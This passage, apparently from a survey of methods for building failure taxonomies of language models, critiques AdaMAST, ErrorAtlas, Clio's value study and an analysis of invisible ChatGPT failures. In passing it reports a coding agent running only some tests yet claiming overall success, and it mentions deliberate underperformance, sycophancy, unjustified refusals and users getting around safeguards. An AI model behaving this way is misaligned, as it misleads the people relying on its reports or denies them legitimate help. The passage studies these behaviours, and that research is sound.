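The result also depends on how the researchers combined the four models' answers. The 0.682 comes from counting a category as present if at least one model reported it. Kappa for AdaMAST's list fell to 0.500 when they required two models and to 0.307 when they required three. They give no corresponding figures for the hand-made list, so the size of its disadvantage under stricter rules is unknown. With two models required, they raised AdaMAST's kappa to 0.725 by asking the annotators to quote evidence and discuss their answers, but they did not do the same for the hand-made list.

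A judge model matched 28 of the 29 AdaMAST categories to a TRAIL category. The paper reasonably presents this as evidence that the new categories are meaningful to people, but it also means that AdaMAST found only one kind of failure with no clear place in TRAIL. Most of what AdaMAST added was detail. For example, TRAIL's "Misreading tool output" corresponds to six narrower AdaMAST categories, including misreading an image and extracting the wrong piece of text.

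The match looks weaker when counted by TRAIL category. Five of TRAIL's 20 categories account for 22 of the 28 matches. The other six matches can cover at most six more, so at least nine TRAIL categories are not the closest match for any AdaMAST category. Some of the nine may be rare in these traces, and a broad AdaMAST category may cover others. But an automated taxonomy can agree well with experts on broad areas and still lack several distinctions that the experts considered worth making.

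### How far taxonomies for different systems overlap

If AdaMAST kept producing the same list, there would be little reason to rebuild it for each system. The researchers tested this with Jaccard overlap, which is the number of categories in both lists divided by the number in at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose two taxonomies have 20 categories each and share five. Together they contain 20 + 20 − 5 = 35 different categories, so their overlap is 5/35, or about 0.14. Overlap ranges from 0 for taxonomies that share no categories to 1 for identical ones.

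AdaMAST's taxonomies for six domains, including competitive programming, mathematics and a simulated marketplace, had an average pairwise overlap of 0.14. The paper describes the taxonomies as sharing 14% of their codes, which understates the overlap. In the example above, each list shares a quarter of its categories with the other.

The lists also differ in length, from 13 categories for a set of mathematics questions to 44 for command-line tasks. The score for those two lists could be no higher than 13/44, or about 0.30, even if the longer list contained every category in the shorter one. Given the lengths in the paper, the average across all six domains could not exceed about 0.64.

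How the researchers matched the categories matters more. A language model writes new names for each taxonomy, and the paper doesn't explain how they decided whether two names meant the same thing when they calculated the 0.14. AdaMAST produced "final output format noncompliance" for one set of traces and "output format violation" for another, which probably describe much the same failure. Matching only identical names would count them as different. Matching by meaning could give a much higher figure, though somebody would have to decide how similar two definitions must be to count as the same.

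When the researchers mapped the taxonomies onto a fixed set of broad failure families, such as looping and running out of context, the average overlap rose to 0.50. This supports their view that the systems share general problems and differ in the details. But part of the increase comes from the method itself, which reduces each taxonomy to families chosen because they occur across domains.

A third figure, 0.47, covers only system-level categories, and here too the matching is unclear. The paper lists four such categories for a mathematics test and four for a reading test, and reports an overlap of 0.50 between them. Two lists of four can't produce that score, because sharing two categories gives 2/6, or 0.33, and sharing three gives 3/5, or 0.60. The researchers must have merged some categories or used other versions of the lists.

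The comparison also lacks a baseline for how much two AdaMAST runs on the same system would overlap. Their lists would probably differ too, just as repeated runs of LOT gave different categories. In one experiment, taxonomies for the same set of mathematics problems had 13, 17, 16 and 21 categories when built from 5, 10, 20 and 40 traces. If repeated runs on one system also overlapped by only 0.14, the low figure would be weak evidence of differences between domains. The overlap between repeated runs is worth measuring first, with categories matched by definition instead of name.

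### Specificity and comparability

Tailored categories are worth having if they help developers more than a general list does. Cemri and colleagues compared AdaMAST with MAST in three kinds of test. An agent used the categories to check its own work while repairing software, a program used them to redesign a team of agents that solve mathematics problems, and a model used them to choose the best of five completed attempts at a task.

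| Test | Without a taxonomy | MAST | AdaMAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair with SWE-agent | 50% | 68% | 70% |
| Software repair with Claude Code | 64.0% | 67.3% | 70.7% |
| Redesigning agents for mathematics | 87.9% | 89.5% | 91.9% |
| Choosing an attempt by terminus-2 | 61.8% | 68.5% | 73.0% |
| Choosing an attempt by Claude Code | 57.5% | 69.0% | 72.4% |
| Choosing an attempt by ForgeCode | 81.8% | 88.8% | 89.9% |

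AdaMAST did best in every test, but its lead over MAST was only 1.1 to 4.5 percentage points. With SWE-agent, that lead was one extra repair out of 50 in a single run. In four of the six tests, most of the improvement came from using any list of failures at all.

It is also unclear how much of the lead comes from tailoring. When the researchers chose among attempts with a taxonomy made for competition mathematics, the results were the same as with the tailored one or slightly better. They attribute this to the selection program, which can ignore unhelpful categories and rely on general signs such as error messages. Tailoring seemed to matter more when a program used the categories to redesign agents. On a set of science questions, accuracy was 37.8% with the tailored taxonomy and 33.3% and 35.6% with taxonomies from two other domains. But the test had only 40 questions, so the larger gap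 is less than two questions on average.

A tailored list can still draw attention to behaviour that a general one would describe vaguely. For Claude Code, AdaMAST produced a category for running only some of the tests and reporting overall success. A judge model found this in 61 of 150 sessions. It was only slightly more common in failed repairs than in successful ones, so a developer looking only for causes of failure might ignore it, but anyone who relies on the agent's reports would probably want to know about it.

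The main drawback of tailoring is that results become harder to compare. Suppose one company finds that 10% of its agents' failures are "coordinator aggregation mismatch", and another finds that 10% of its own are "edge-case omission". These figures don't show whose agents are more reliable. The fixed axes allow a rough comparison, but a system without separate roles may have no role-specific categories, which would make its other shares larger.

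Comparisons over time have a similar problem if the taxonomy keeps changing. During the mathematics experiment, 12 of 28 categories stopped appearing by the 92nd round of redesign. Cemri and colleagues interpret this as a change in what fails, but some categories may have disappeared only because a revision merged or removed them. To compare four finished designs, the researchers applied a single fixed version of the taxonomy to all of them.

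Developers who build their own taxonomies also risk overlooking failures that other people have already named. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises developers to start with traces from their own system rather than with preset categories such as planning or tool use. But it acknowledges that an early taxonomy for one project omitted the failures that dominated the traces, even though public taxonomies had related categories.

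It therefore makes sense to build the specific list first and then match each category to a public one, as AdaMAST did with TRAIL. A developer can use the specific categories to repair a system and the public ones to compare it with others. The developer can also search the traces again for failures in any unmatched public category, and any unmatched specific category is a candidate for the public list.

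## Errors on benchmarks across 83 models: ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas

AdaMAST builds a separate taxonomy for each system, which makes systems hard to compare. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues published ErrorMap in 2026. This method can also build a taxonomy for a single benchmark, but in their largest project they pooled wrong answers from 83 models on 35 datasets and derived one list of 17 error categories, called ErrorAtlas. If taxonomies leave things out because they draw on too few models and tasks, ErrorAtlas should leave out less than most.

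### How a wrong answer gets a category

An annotator model, gpt-oss-120b, does the work in five steps.

1. It reads the question, the wrong answer, any reference answer and up to three correct answers from other models. From the correct material, it lists the criteria that a good answer must meet.
2. It checks the wrong answer against each criterion and quotes evidence.
3. It names the first major error that led to the wrong result, in a short summary and a free-form label.
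4. It reads the labels in batches of 500. It drafts categories from the first batch, revises them after each later batch and reviews the finished list.
5. It assigns each error to one category, or to "other" if none fits. It can then repeat the last two steps within a category to create subcategories.

ErrorMap's annotator is given the question, unlike the CoT Encyclopedia's, so it can detect when a model ignored part of a request. It is also given correct answers, so it doesn't have to solve every problem itself.

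Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite gave one of the wrong answers when it had to solve a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001 in positive integers. The solutions are the three orderings of 10, 10 and 1. The model tried 12, 11 and 10 as the largest number and found all three solutions, but its final answer included only (1, 10, 10).

The annotator listed six criteria for this problem. It judged that the answer met three, including setting an upper limit on the numbers, and partly met two. The answer failed the sixth because it never stated that there were no other solutions. The annotator labelled the error "Incomplete solution set", and the researchers present it as an example of the category "missing required element".

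The diagnosis is convincing, but the model also stopped its search without checking 9 as the largest number. That case has no solution, so the omission did no harm, but it left a gap in the argument. ErrorAtlas has a category for incomplete reasoning, but the gap was not counted there because each wrong answer gets only one category.

The batch method comes from *TnT-LLM* (Wan, Safavi and colleagues, 2024), which categorised conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot by users' intentions and the subjects discussed, rather than by how the model behaved. GPT-4 summarised each conversation, drafted categories from 200 summaries and revised them with each further batch of 200. The researchers compared this to stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, in which each small batch of data slightly adjusts the model. ErrorMap adapts TnT-LLM's prompts to errors and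 borrows two of its tests.

In both systems, the annotator can rename, merge or delete categories as it goes. *Reasoning Jury* (2026), which classifies defects in reasoning traces, is stricter. While the list is growing, the annotator must keep every existing category and may add one only for a defect that fits none of them. This prevents later batches from erasing a rare category found early, although a separate step consolidates the list.

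### Seventeen categories

The researchers sampled 7,049 wrong answers, about 10% of the failures. The table gives each category's share of the sampled errors and the number of datasets and models in which it occurred.

| Category | Share | Datasets (of 35) | Models (of 83) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing required element | 15.6% | 31 | 82 |
| Specification misinterpretation | 11.5% | 27 | 70 |
| Logical reasoning error | 9.1% | 25 | 56 |
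| Incorrect identification | 9.0% | 21 | 56 |
| Computation error | 8.5% | 22 | 54 |
| Output formatting error | 7.7% | 23 | 76 |
| Irrelevant or extraneous content | 7.1% | 24 | 53 |
| Factual error | 5.7% | 22 | 49 |
| Incomplete reasoning | 5.0% | 17 | 44 |
| Counting or enumeration error | 4.7% | 11 | 44 |
| Answer selection error | 4.4% | 16 | 37 |
| Naming or symbol error | 3.2% | 18 | 29 |
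| Tool or API usage error | 2.8% | 16 | 19 |
| Unit conversion error | 1.8% | 12 | 23 |
| Inappropriate refusal | 1.4% | 8 | 25 |
| False positive detection | 1.0% | 8 | 16 |
| Error detection failure | 0.7% | 6 | 11 |

The most common category, "missing required element", covers answers that leave out something the task called for. It occurred in all but one of the models, yet a list of reasoning habits or invented facts would not include it. The researchers found little discussion of it outside work on information retrieval. They may slightly overstate the neglect, since MAST's "disobeying the task specification" partly overlaps with this category for agents.

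The number of "missing" elements depends partly on the reference answers. When asked what the drug Tasmar contains, GPT-4o named the active ingredient and explained what the drug is for. The reference also lists 13 inactive ingredients, so the annotator diagnosed an omission, though many people who ask that question would be satisfied with the active ingredient. A benchmark with long reference answers will tend to produce more "missing" elements than one with short answers, even if the models behave the same way.

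The category is also very broad. Its subcategories include empty outputs, missing historical background and failures to repeat a prompt word for word. Some smaller categories also contain odd combinations. "Inappropriate refusal" means refusing without good reason, but one of its subcategories is the opposite problem, "Failure to Refuse Disallowed". The annotator probably put it there because no other category on the list fit better.

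The 17 categories in ErrorAtlas are weak evidence of how many kinds of error exist. In *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) distinguish the categories researchers choose from the underlying ways models fail, which nobody observes directly. Published error taxonomies usually have between 8 and 20 categories, which they take as evidence that failures are repetitive. But ErrorMap's prompts limit each list to 25 categories and ask for general skills, such as "Factual Error" instead of "Incorrect Anatomical Knowledge", so a short list was likely however varied the failures were. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that such totals don't show how the number of categories grows as researchers examine more failures.

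### How varied the sources are

The 35 datasets are less varied than they may seem. Fourteen come from one benchmark of how well models call software tools, and eight come from one collection of medical tasks. Two of the four programming datasets are extended versions of the other two. None mainly tests safety, flattery or how a model responds to a distressed user.

The 83 models are also not independent sources of errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a study of over 350 models, found that on one leaderboard two models agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong. Models from the same provider or with the same architecture had more similar errors. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even across providers and architectures. Adding another strong model may therefore reveal fewer new errors than it would if models' errors were independent.

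Pooling also leaves few failures per model, about 85 on average. If a habit accounts for 1% of one model's failures, a sample of 85 has only about a 57% chance of including at least one example, and a single label is unlikely to get its own entry in a list of at most 25. A taxonomy built from that model alone would be more likely to include the habit.

Pooling provides a common set of categories for comparing models. On one group of benchmarks, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite omitted required elements more often than the other models examined but made the fewest formatting errors. Gemini 1.5 Pro made fewer computation errors than the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages in the table may be a poor guide to current ones.

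### Comparison with human experts on MMLU-Pro

The researchers also used ErrorMap to build a separate taxonomy for the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro. This let them compare it with an analysis by people. For *MMLU-Pro* (2024), the paper that introduced the test, expert annotators had examined 120 randomly chosen errors by GPT-4o and judged the cause of each:

| Cause, according to the experts | Share |
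|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 39% |
| Lack of specific knowledge | 35% |
| Calculation error | 12% |
| No option selected | 5% |
| Misunderstood question | 4% |
| Problem in generating the response | 2% |
| Mistake in the benchmark's own answer | 2% |
| Mistake in extracting the model's answer | 1% |

ErrorMap produced five categories for MMLU-Pro, two of which corresponded to a single category in the experts' analysis. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report that the distribution of errors was similar to the experts'. This is good evidence that the method can recover the main causes of errors without weeks of expert work. But similar totals don't show that ErrorMap and the experts agreed about individual answers, because each could attribute 39% of errors to reasoning and choose different ones.

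ErrorMap had no equivalent for four of the causes that the experts found outside the main groups, which together made up 10% of the errors. These were no selection, generation problems, benchmark mistakes and extraction mistakes. The last two matter in particular because the model may have answered correctly. For example, *MMLU-Pro*'s scoring program picks an option at random if it can't find the model's answer. ErrorMap's annotator can leave the diagnosis blank if it finds no error, but it receives the benchmark's answer as a reference, which makes it more likely to attribute the mistake to the model.

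The choice of error categories also affects what the errors appear to be. When the researchers applied the general ErrorAtlas categories to MMLU-Pro and two other difficult benchmarks, only 3% of the errors were classified as factual, whereas the experts had attributed 35% of GPT-4o's errors on MMLU-Pro to missing knowledge. Some difference is expected because the figures cover different models and questions (one of the added benchmarks is pure mathematics). But ErrorAtlas has no category for missing knowledge as such, and some errors caused by it were probably classified as "incorrect identification" or "logical reasoning error". A developer deciding whether to improve a model's knowledge or its reasoning could draw opposite conclusions from the two lists.

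### The 95.2% coverage figure

The paper reports that ErrorAtlas covers 95.2% of errors. Like TnT-LLM, it uses a residual category to measure coverage. The researchers counted three groups as uncovered:

- errors in "other" (1, according to the text)
- errors in "hard to analyze", for answers with too little information to diagnose (48)
- errors in rare or uninformative categories that the researchers left out of ErrorAtlas.

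This measure is stricter than many because it includes the third group. The researchers could have counted only "other" and "hard to analyze" and reported coverage above 99%.

However, the exact figure is hard to reproduce because the text doesn't make clear whether its total of 295 errors includes the first two groups, and the appendix table of categories gives different numbers.

| Reading | Uncovered | Coverage |
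|---|---|---|
| The 295 errors include all three groups | 295 of 7,049 | 95.8% |
| The 295 errors are only the third group | 344 of 7,049 | 95.1% |
| Appendix table ("other" 0.8%, "hard to analyze" 0.16%) | 0.96% | 99.0% |

None of these gives 95.2%. The appendix table also shows "other" errors from 15 models and four datasets, which is impossible if there was only one such error. The table's percentages add up to 100% without the rare categories, so it can't be used to check the 95.2%. These discrepancies are small, and on any reading nearly all the sampled errors received a category.

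A more serious problem is that the researchers almost certainly measured coverage on the same failures they used to build the taxonomy. They don't mention setting any aside, and the number of calls they report leaves no room for a separate test set. Diagnosing 7,049 failures takes one call to the annotator for each. Grouping the labels in batches of 500 and assigning them in batches of 50 takes about 156 more. The total is 7,205, and the paper reports approximately 7,200 for all of ErrorAtlas.

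The annotator had therefore already revised the categories to fit these errors. Wan and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their categories on about 2,000 conversations they had not used to build them. Fewer than 0.5% went into "other". This is a better test of whether categories fit new material, though the new conversations came from the same service and ten weeks as the earlier ones.

A more informative test of ErrorAtlas would leave out whole datasets or model families, build the categories from the rest, and count how many of the omitted failures fit. Publishing the rare categories would also help, because new kinds of failure are most likely to be among the errors in the rare and uninformative categories. If the 295 errors include all three groups, these categories contain 246 errors, or 3.5% of the sample.

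Broad categories can also inflate coverage, as "answers outright" did in the example of ten answers. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) had three models describe errors in reasoning about software vulnerabilities without showing them a list of categories. The researchers then matched the descriptions to eight existing categories, and all but 21 of 41,365 fit. This order is a good precaution because the list can't influence what the models notice, but descriptions often fit easily into categories as broad as "scope error".

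### Why 92% accuracy is a weak result

To test whether errors were in the right categories, the researchers gave a judge model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an error with both its assigned category and a random alternative from the taxonomy. The judge chose the assigned category 92% of the time.

Guessing would give 50%, but the test is easier than that suggests because the random alternative is usually clearly wrong. If a model adds two numbers incorrectly, almost any judge will prefer "computation error" to "inappropriate refusal". It is harder to choose between similar categories, such as "missing required element" and "incomplete reasoning", but a random draw rarely produces such a pair.

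Suppose the annotator gave every error its second-best category. A perfect judge would reject that label only when the random alternative was the best category. With 17 categories, this would happen in 1 of 16 draws on average, so the annotator would score 15/16, or 93.75%, without a single correct label. The real annotator was surely much more accurate than that, but a score of 92% doesn't prove it.

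The test also can't detect missing categories, because the judge can pick the closer label even when neither describes the error. TnT-LLM's version did offer a "None" option, but Wan and colleagues told raters to use it as little as possible. They also had three people do the task, who agreed only moderately (kappa of about 0.48). A harder test would offer the judge all 17 categories and "none of these", or pair the assigned category with its closest neighbour.

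### Repeating the analysis with other prompts, samples and models

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues checked the stability of the diagnoses and the categories separately. For the diagnoses, they reworded the prompt and compared the new labels with the original ones. In 75 of the 100 pairs they examined by hand, the two labels described much the same error with different wording or detail. In the other 25, the labels named different errors. The researchers suggest this may be because a single mistake can have several reasonable descriptions. Even so, many individual diagnoses depend on the prompt's wording.

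They then rebuilt the taxonomy in two ways. In the table, precision is the share of new categories that match an original one, and recall is the share of original categories that reappear in the new list.

| Change | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Larger sample (15% of failures) and reworded prompt | 88% | 88% |
| Smaller sample (5%) and a smaller model, Qwen-30B | 100% | 52% |

The first result is reassuring for the common categories, since the larger run missed only the two rarest, "false positive detection" and "error detection failure". But the researchers matched categories by hand, and some of their matches were generous. They paired "counting or enumeration error" with "Statistical or Probability Miscalculation", "naming or symbol error" with "Data Retrieval or Lookup Error", and "unit conversion error" with "Incorrect Data Handling". Without those three matches, recall falls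 from 15 of 17 categories to 12, or 71%.

The second run missed eight of the 17 categories, including factual errors, irrelevant content and tool errors. The researchers suggest that the sample was too small, but they also switched to a smaller annotator model for that run, which could equally explain the misses. Running both models on the same sample would separate the two explanations. No run tested a strong annotator from another developer.

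### Behaviour that more models would not reveal

ErrorMap examines only failures, so a model that flatters the user, invents a source or reports a check it never made is left out if its final answer is correct. Adding more models doesn't fix this, because the same filter applies to all of them. The annotator also describes each failure in terms of a skill the model didn't demonstrate, so if a model understood a request and deliberately did it badly, ErrorMap would probably record a lack of ability.

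Keeping only the first major error hides any later ones. In another example from the paper, a model had to count the regions that nine planes create in space. The correct answer was 48, but the model gave 166. The annotator concluded that the model had used the formula for planes in general position (with no special alignment), which did not apply. But that formula gives 130 for nine planes, so the model must have made a second mistake, which the annotator didn't record.

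The rule can also distort comparisons between models. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) also records only the first error in each data analysis. Stronger models made fewer early mistakes, such as choosing the wrong variables, and more of their recorded errors came from later stages. Weaker models may have made the same late mistakes just as often, but these weren't recorded if they followed an early one. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) avoids this by marking and categorising every faulty passage in an agent's trace, whether or not the final answer was correct.

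ErrorMap can't diagnose why an answer is wrong if the model gives no explanation. If a model responds to a multiple-choice question with only "C", the annotator has no reasoning to examine and can't tell a miscalculation from a guess. The researchers accept this limit and add that even a full explanation may not reflect everything that happened inside the model.

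## Behaviour in real conversations: values in Claude and unnoticed failures in ChatGPT

Benchmark questions limit a taxonomy to behaviour that somebody thought of testing. Two teams instead built taxonomies from conversations that people had for their own purposes. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, catalogued the values Claude expresses. Christopher Potts and Moritz Sudhof catalogued ChatGPT's failures that users didn't complain about. Real conversations can contain behaviour that no benchmark would bring out, but they have no answer key, and what they contain depends on who happened to use the service.

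### How Clio sorts private conversations

Anthropic uses a six-step system called Clio to find patterns in its users' conversations without having staff read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues describe it in *Clio* (2024).

1. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. Tamkin and colleagues call the answer a "facet".
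2. Clio computes an embedding of each answer and groups the embeddings with a program called k-means. The program starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each answer to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats.
3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model reads examples from each remaining group and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
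5. A model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.
6. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad ones down to thousands of narrow ones.

The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. It identified the right broad category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can sort conversations by topic, but weaker evidence that it can sort them by behaviour, which is often harder to recognise.

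The third step matters most for coverage because it deliberately removes rare patterns. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single extreme case and can't prove that a behaviour is absent. Anthropic drops the size limits when its safety staff look for misuse, so the privacy rules cause the omission, not the clustering.

### From 700,000 conversations to 3,307 values

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (*Values in the Wild*, 2025) adapted Clio to study which values Claude expresses. They define a value as any consideration about what is good or desirable that appears to influence a reply to a subjective request. They judge this from the reply alone and make no claim about the model's internals.

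The researchers began with 700,000 conversations held on the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai between 18 and 25 February 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the replies in 91% of them. Claude 3.5 Haiku then rated each conversation from 1 to 4 by how much subjective judgement it required. Examples of the four levels, in order, are naming the capital of France, explaining the symptoms of diabetes, planning a trip to Italy, and advising somebody whether to change careers. The researchers kept levels 3 and 4, which left 308,210 conversations, or 44% of the total.

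This filter removes conversations where values are unlikely to matter, but it also removes some behaviour. A model explaining the symptoms of diabetes can reassure the user, alarm them or express uncertainty, but none of these behaviours could enter the taxonomy from a level 2 conversation.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each remaining conversation and labelled each value in Claude's replies with one to four words. Its instructions were to look for values that Claude endorsed, introduced or implied by redirecting a request. For example, when a user complains that their job doesn't suit them, the label might be "personal agency" if Claude suggests reshaping the role, or "professional growth" if it suggests using the job to learn new skills.

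An ordinary completed task can also receive several value labels. Huang and colleagues illustrate the method with a WildChat conversation in which a user asks for a shorter title for a plastic dessert sold online, and the chatbot writes one. The annotator model listed "helpfulness", "efficiency", "clarity" and "practical competence". When the researchers asked only for values the chatbot had stated explicitly, the answer was "none".

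The five most common values fit this picture of a competent assistant:

| Value | Share of subjective conversations |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 23.4% |
| Professionalism | 22.9% |
| Transparency | 17.4% |
| Clarity | 16.6% |
| Thoroughness | 14.3% |

The annotator named four values per conversation on average and found at least one in 98.6% of conversations. This sample coverage figure isn't very informative, because "helpfulness" fits almost any reply that does what the user asked.

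The rarer values are more revealing. "Healthy boundaries" was unusually common in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. A few labels, such as "dominance" and "amorality", led Anthropic's safety teams to conversations in which users may have got around Claude's safeguards. A list based on Anthropic's own aims would probably have included neither label. But the privacy steps deleted any value that appeared in only one or a few conversations, so the total of 3,307 excludes the rarest values.

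### How the values came to have four levels

A program similar to Clio's arranged the values in a hierarchy. At each level it grouped similar values, and a model proposed broader categories, merged duplicates and assigned each value to a parent category. The researchers then reviewed every category and rewrote unclear or inaccurate names.

The number of levels and the number of categories at the top were not findings. The researchers asked for four levels and five top categories, and a formula set the targets in between:

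size of a level / size of the level below = (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L − 1))

Here *n_base* is 3,307, *n_top* is 5 and *L* is 4, so each level should be about 0.115 times the size of the one below. This gives targets of roughly 380, 44 and 5 categories. The actual levels have 266, 26 and 5, presumably because the model merged duplicates.

| Top category | Share of all value mentions | What it covers |
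|---|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% | Efficiency, quality and getting things done |
| Epistemic | 22.2% | Knowledge, logic and careful analysis |
| Social | 21.4% | Relationships, community and respect |
| Protective | 13.9% | Safety, security and preventing harm |
| Personal | 11.1% | Growth, self-expression and wellbeing |

The total of 3,307 values also depends on how specific the annotator's labels were. Autonomy appears as "patient autonomy" in healthcare, "learner autonomy" in education and "team autonomy" at work. These distinctions are useful to somebody studying medical advice, but they partly record the topic of the conversation. An annotator using broader labels could have counted all three as one value.

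### Claude as the annotator of Claude

Six people checked the method on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. For each conversation, a reviewer considered which values they would have named and whether the model's list covered them. The lists passed in 79 of the 80 cases (98.8%). Asking reviewers this is better than asking whether an analysis looks reasonable, because it makes them think about omissions. But the researchers didn't measure whether reviewers agreed with each other, and conversations submitted as feedback may be unusual.

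The reviewers also had difficulties that a high pass rate doesn't reflect. They struggled to separate the helpfulness expected of any assistant from something exceptional, and they were unsure what to do when Claude wrote a prayer at a user's request. "Religious devotion" shapes the text of the prayer, but it is doubtful that Claude expresses that value as its own.

Another problem is that Anthropic chose Claude models to name the values in replies that Claude models had written. Huang and colleagues accept that Claude may be predisposed to find helpfulness because its training emphasises it, but add that it may also be better at recognising the principles behind another Claude model's replies. Both effects are plausible, and separating them would require a model from another company to label the same conversations.

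This affects one of the paper's main conclusions, which suggests that Claude is generally behaving as intended because many of the values fit Anthropic's training aims of being helpful, honest and harmless. Training with those aims may also have taught the annotator to describe behaviour in those terms. In another of the paper's WildChat examples, a user twice asks ChatGPT to argue that currency trading is forbidden in Islam. Both times, ChatGPT declines to take a position and recommends asking a scholar. The annotator recorded "epistemic humility", "religious respect", "neutrality" and "deference to expertise", but a less sympathetic reader might have recorded that ChatGPT avoided the task.

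A taxonomy of values can also fail to identify flattery. In 20.1% of the supportive exchanges where the user expressed any values, Claude expressed at least one of the same values. The researchers leave open whether this is proper responsiveness or sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Either could appear in the taxonomy as "encouragement".

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) provide some evidence on other annotators in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*. They had models debate who was to blame in 1,000 personal disputes from Reddit. To describe the arguments, they reduced a middle level of Anthropic's taxonomy to 48 values relevant to such disputes. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose up to five values for each argument, and the researchers used Jaccard overlap to compare its choices with those of other annotators.

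| Compared with | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash again, with different settings | 0.64 |
| GPT-5 | 0.55 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.53 |
| A person (100 arguments) | 0.53 |

If both annotators choose five values, an overlap of 0.64 means they share about 3.9 on average, and 0.53 means about 3.5. Using an annotator from a different company therefore made only a modest difference beyond the variation within one model. This is mildly reassuring about Anthropic's labels. But no Claude model was among the annotators, and they all chose from 48 values that Claude had originally named, so the comparison can't show which values GPT-5 would have proposed from Claude's conversations without a list.

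### A bottom-up list reused as a fixed one

Sachdeva and van Nuenen stress that the taxonomy reflects one family of models in the role of an assistant, and they checked which values occurred in their material before choosing the 48. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) instead takes all 266 categories from the second-lowest level as they stand and clusters them.

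Anthropic researchers later condensed the 3,307 values by hand into a fixed list of 339 for *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026. A Claude-based tool then marked each value as present or absent in 309,815 conversations with three newer models, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, in 20 languages. The researchers reduced the results to four axes, such as warmth against rigour.

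A fixed list makes sense for comparing models, and the results match some independent impressions. Opus 4.7 leaned towards caution, for example, and users had remarked that it hedges more than other models. But the list came mostly from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's conversations in one week of February 2025. If Opus 4.7 expresses a value that the older model never did, the annotator has nowhere to record it. The four axes also capture only 15% of the variation in the labels, so two models could match on all four and still differ in many ways. Extracting values from the new conversations without a list, as the researchers did in 2025, would show whether the 339 categories are still enough.

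### Failures that users didn't mention

Outsiders can't repeat the Claude study because Anthropic has released the taxonomy and the frequency of each value, but not the conversations. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, instead used WildChat, a public dataset of 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. People got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting the organisers publish their conversations with identifying details removed. The replies came mainly from GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4.

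Potts and Sudhof kept the 478,498 conversations in English. They then removed those that consisted only of an immediate refusal and those labelled adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable in WildChat. They drew a random sample from the rest.

Each of these filters removes behaviour that could have suggested a category. ErrorAtlas includes unjustified refusals, but a taxonomy built from this sample has little chance to include them. The sample also leaves out most attempts to get harmful material from the model, and with them any cases where it complied. More than half of WildChat is not in English, and behaviour in those conversations could not suggest a category either.

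The researchers call a failure "invisible" if something went wrong but the user gave no overt sign of it. A user who writes "that's wrong" makes a failure visible. One who thanks the chatbot for a false answer does not. After reading conversations themselves, the researchers settled on eight kinds of invisible failure, which they call archetypes:

| Archetype | What happens |
|---|---|
| The confidence trap | The model states something false with confidence and the user accepts it |
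| The silent mismatch | A plausible reply serves a different goal from the user's |
| The drift | The conversation loses its connection with the user's goal |
| The death spiral | The model keeps repeating itself despite corrections |
| The contradiction unravel | The model contradicts an earlier statement without acknowledging it |
| The walkaway | The user leaves with the goal unmet and doesn't complain |
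| The partial recovery | The model or user corrects a problem, but only in part |
| The mystery failure | The user's goal is unmet and no other archetype explains why |

### From 28 tags to eight archetypes

In the first version of the paper, from March 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked which of 28 tags applied to a conversation, and fixed rules mapped combinations of those tags to archetypes.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks which US city had the most gun murders in 2019, and ChatGPT answers Baltimore. The user asks for the number and gets 348 homicides, then asks about Chicago and gets 492. When the user asks again which city had the most homicides, ChatGPT answers Chicago and doesn't mention its earlier answer. The annotator applied tags for failing the user's goal, false confidence and self-contradiction. The rules converted these tags into "the confidence trap" and "the contradiction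 unravel".

The rules let anyone see why a conversation received its label, but they can't correct a mistake in the tags. If the annotator had noticed only that ChatGPT failed to meet the user's goal, the conversation would presumably have been labelled a mystery failure. The example also shows that it can be unclear whether a failure is visible or invisible, since a user who asks much the same question again may have noticed the problem.

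This version found 29,640 failures, of which 78%, or about 23,000, were invisible. A company that watches only for complaints would miss most of the failures the annotator detected.

The definition of an invisible failure accounts for part of the 78%, however. A user who sends only one message doesn't react to the reply, so a failure in such a conversation is almost certain to be invisible. In the revised paper's sample, 63% of conversations had only one user message. In the first version, 54.7% of failures in conversations with more than one user message were invisible. This is a better estimate than 78% of how often users stay silent when they could have objected.

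### What the mystery failure measures

In the first version, the third most common archetype was the mystery failure, a residual category for invisible failures that matched none of the other seven archetypes. This category guaranteed 100% nominal coverage, whatever the conversations contained. The share of failures that matched at least one of the seven specific archetypes is more informative, and the mystery failure's high rank means that this share was well below 100%.

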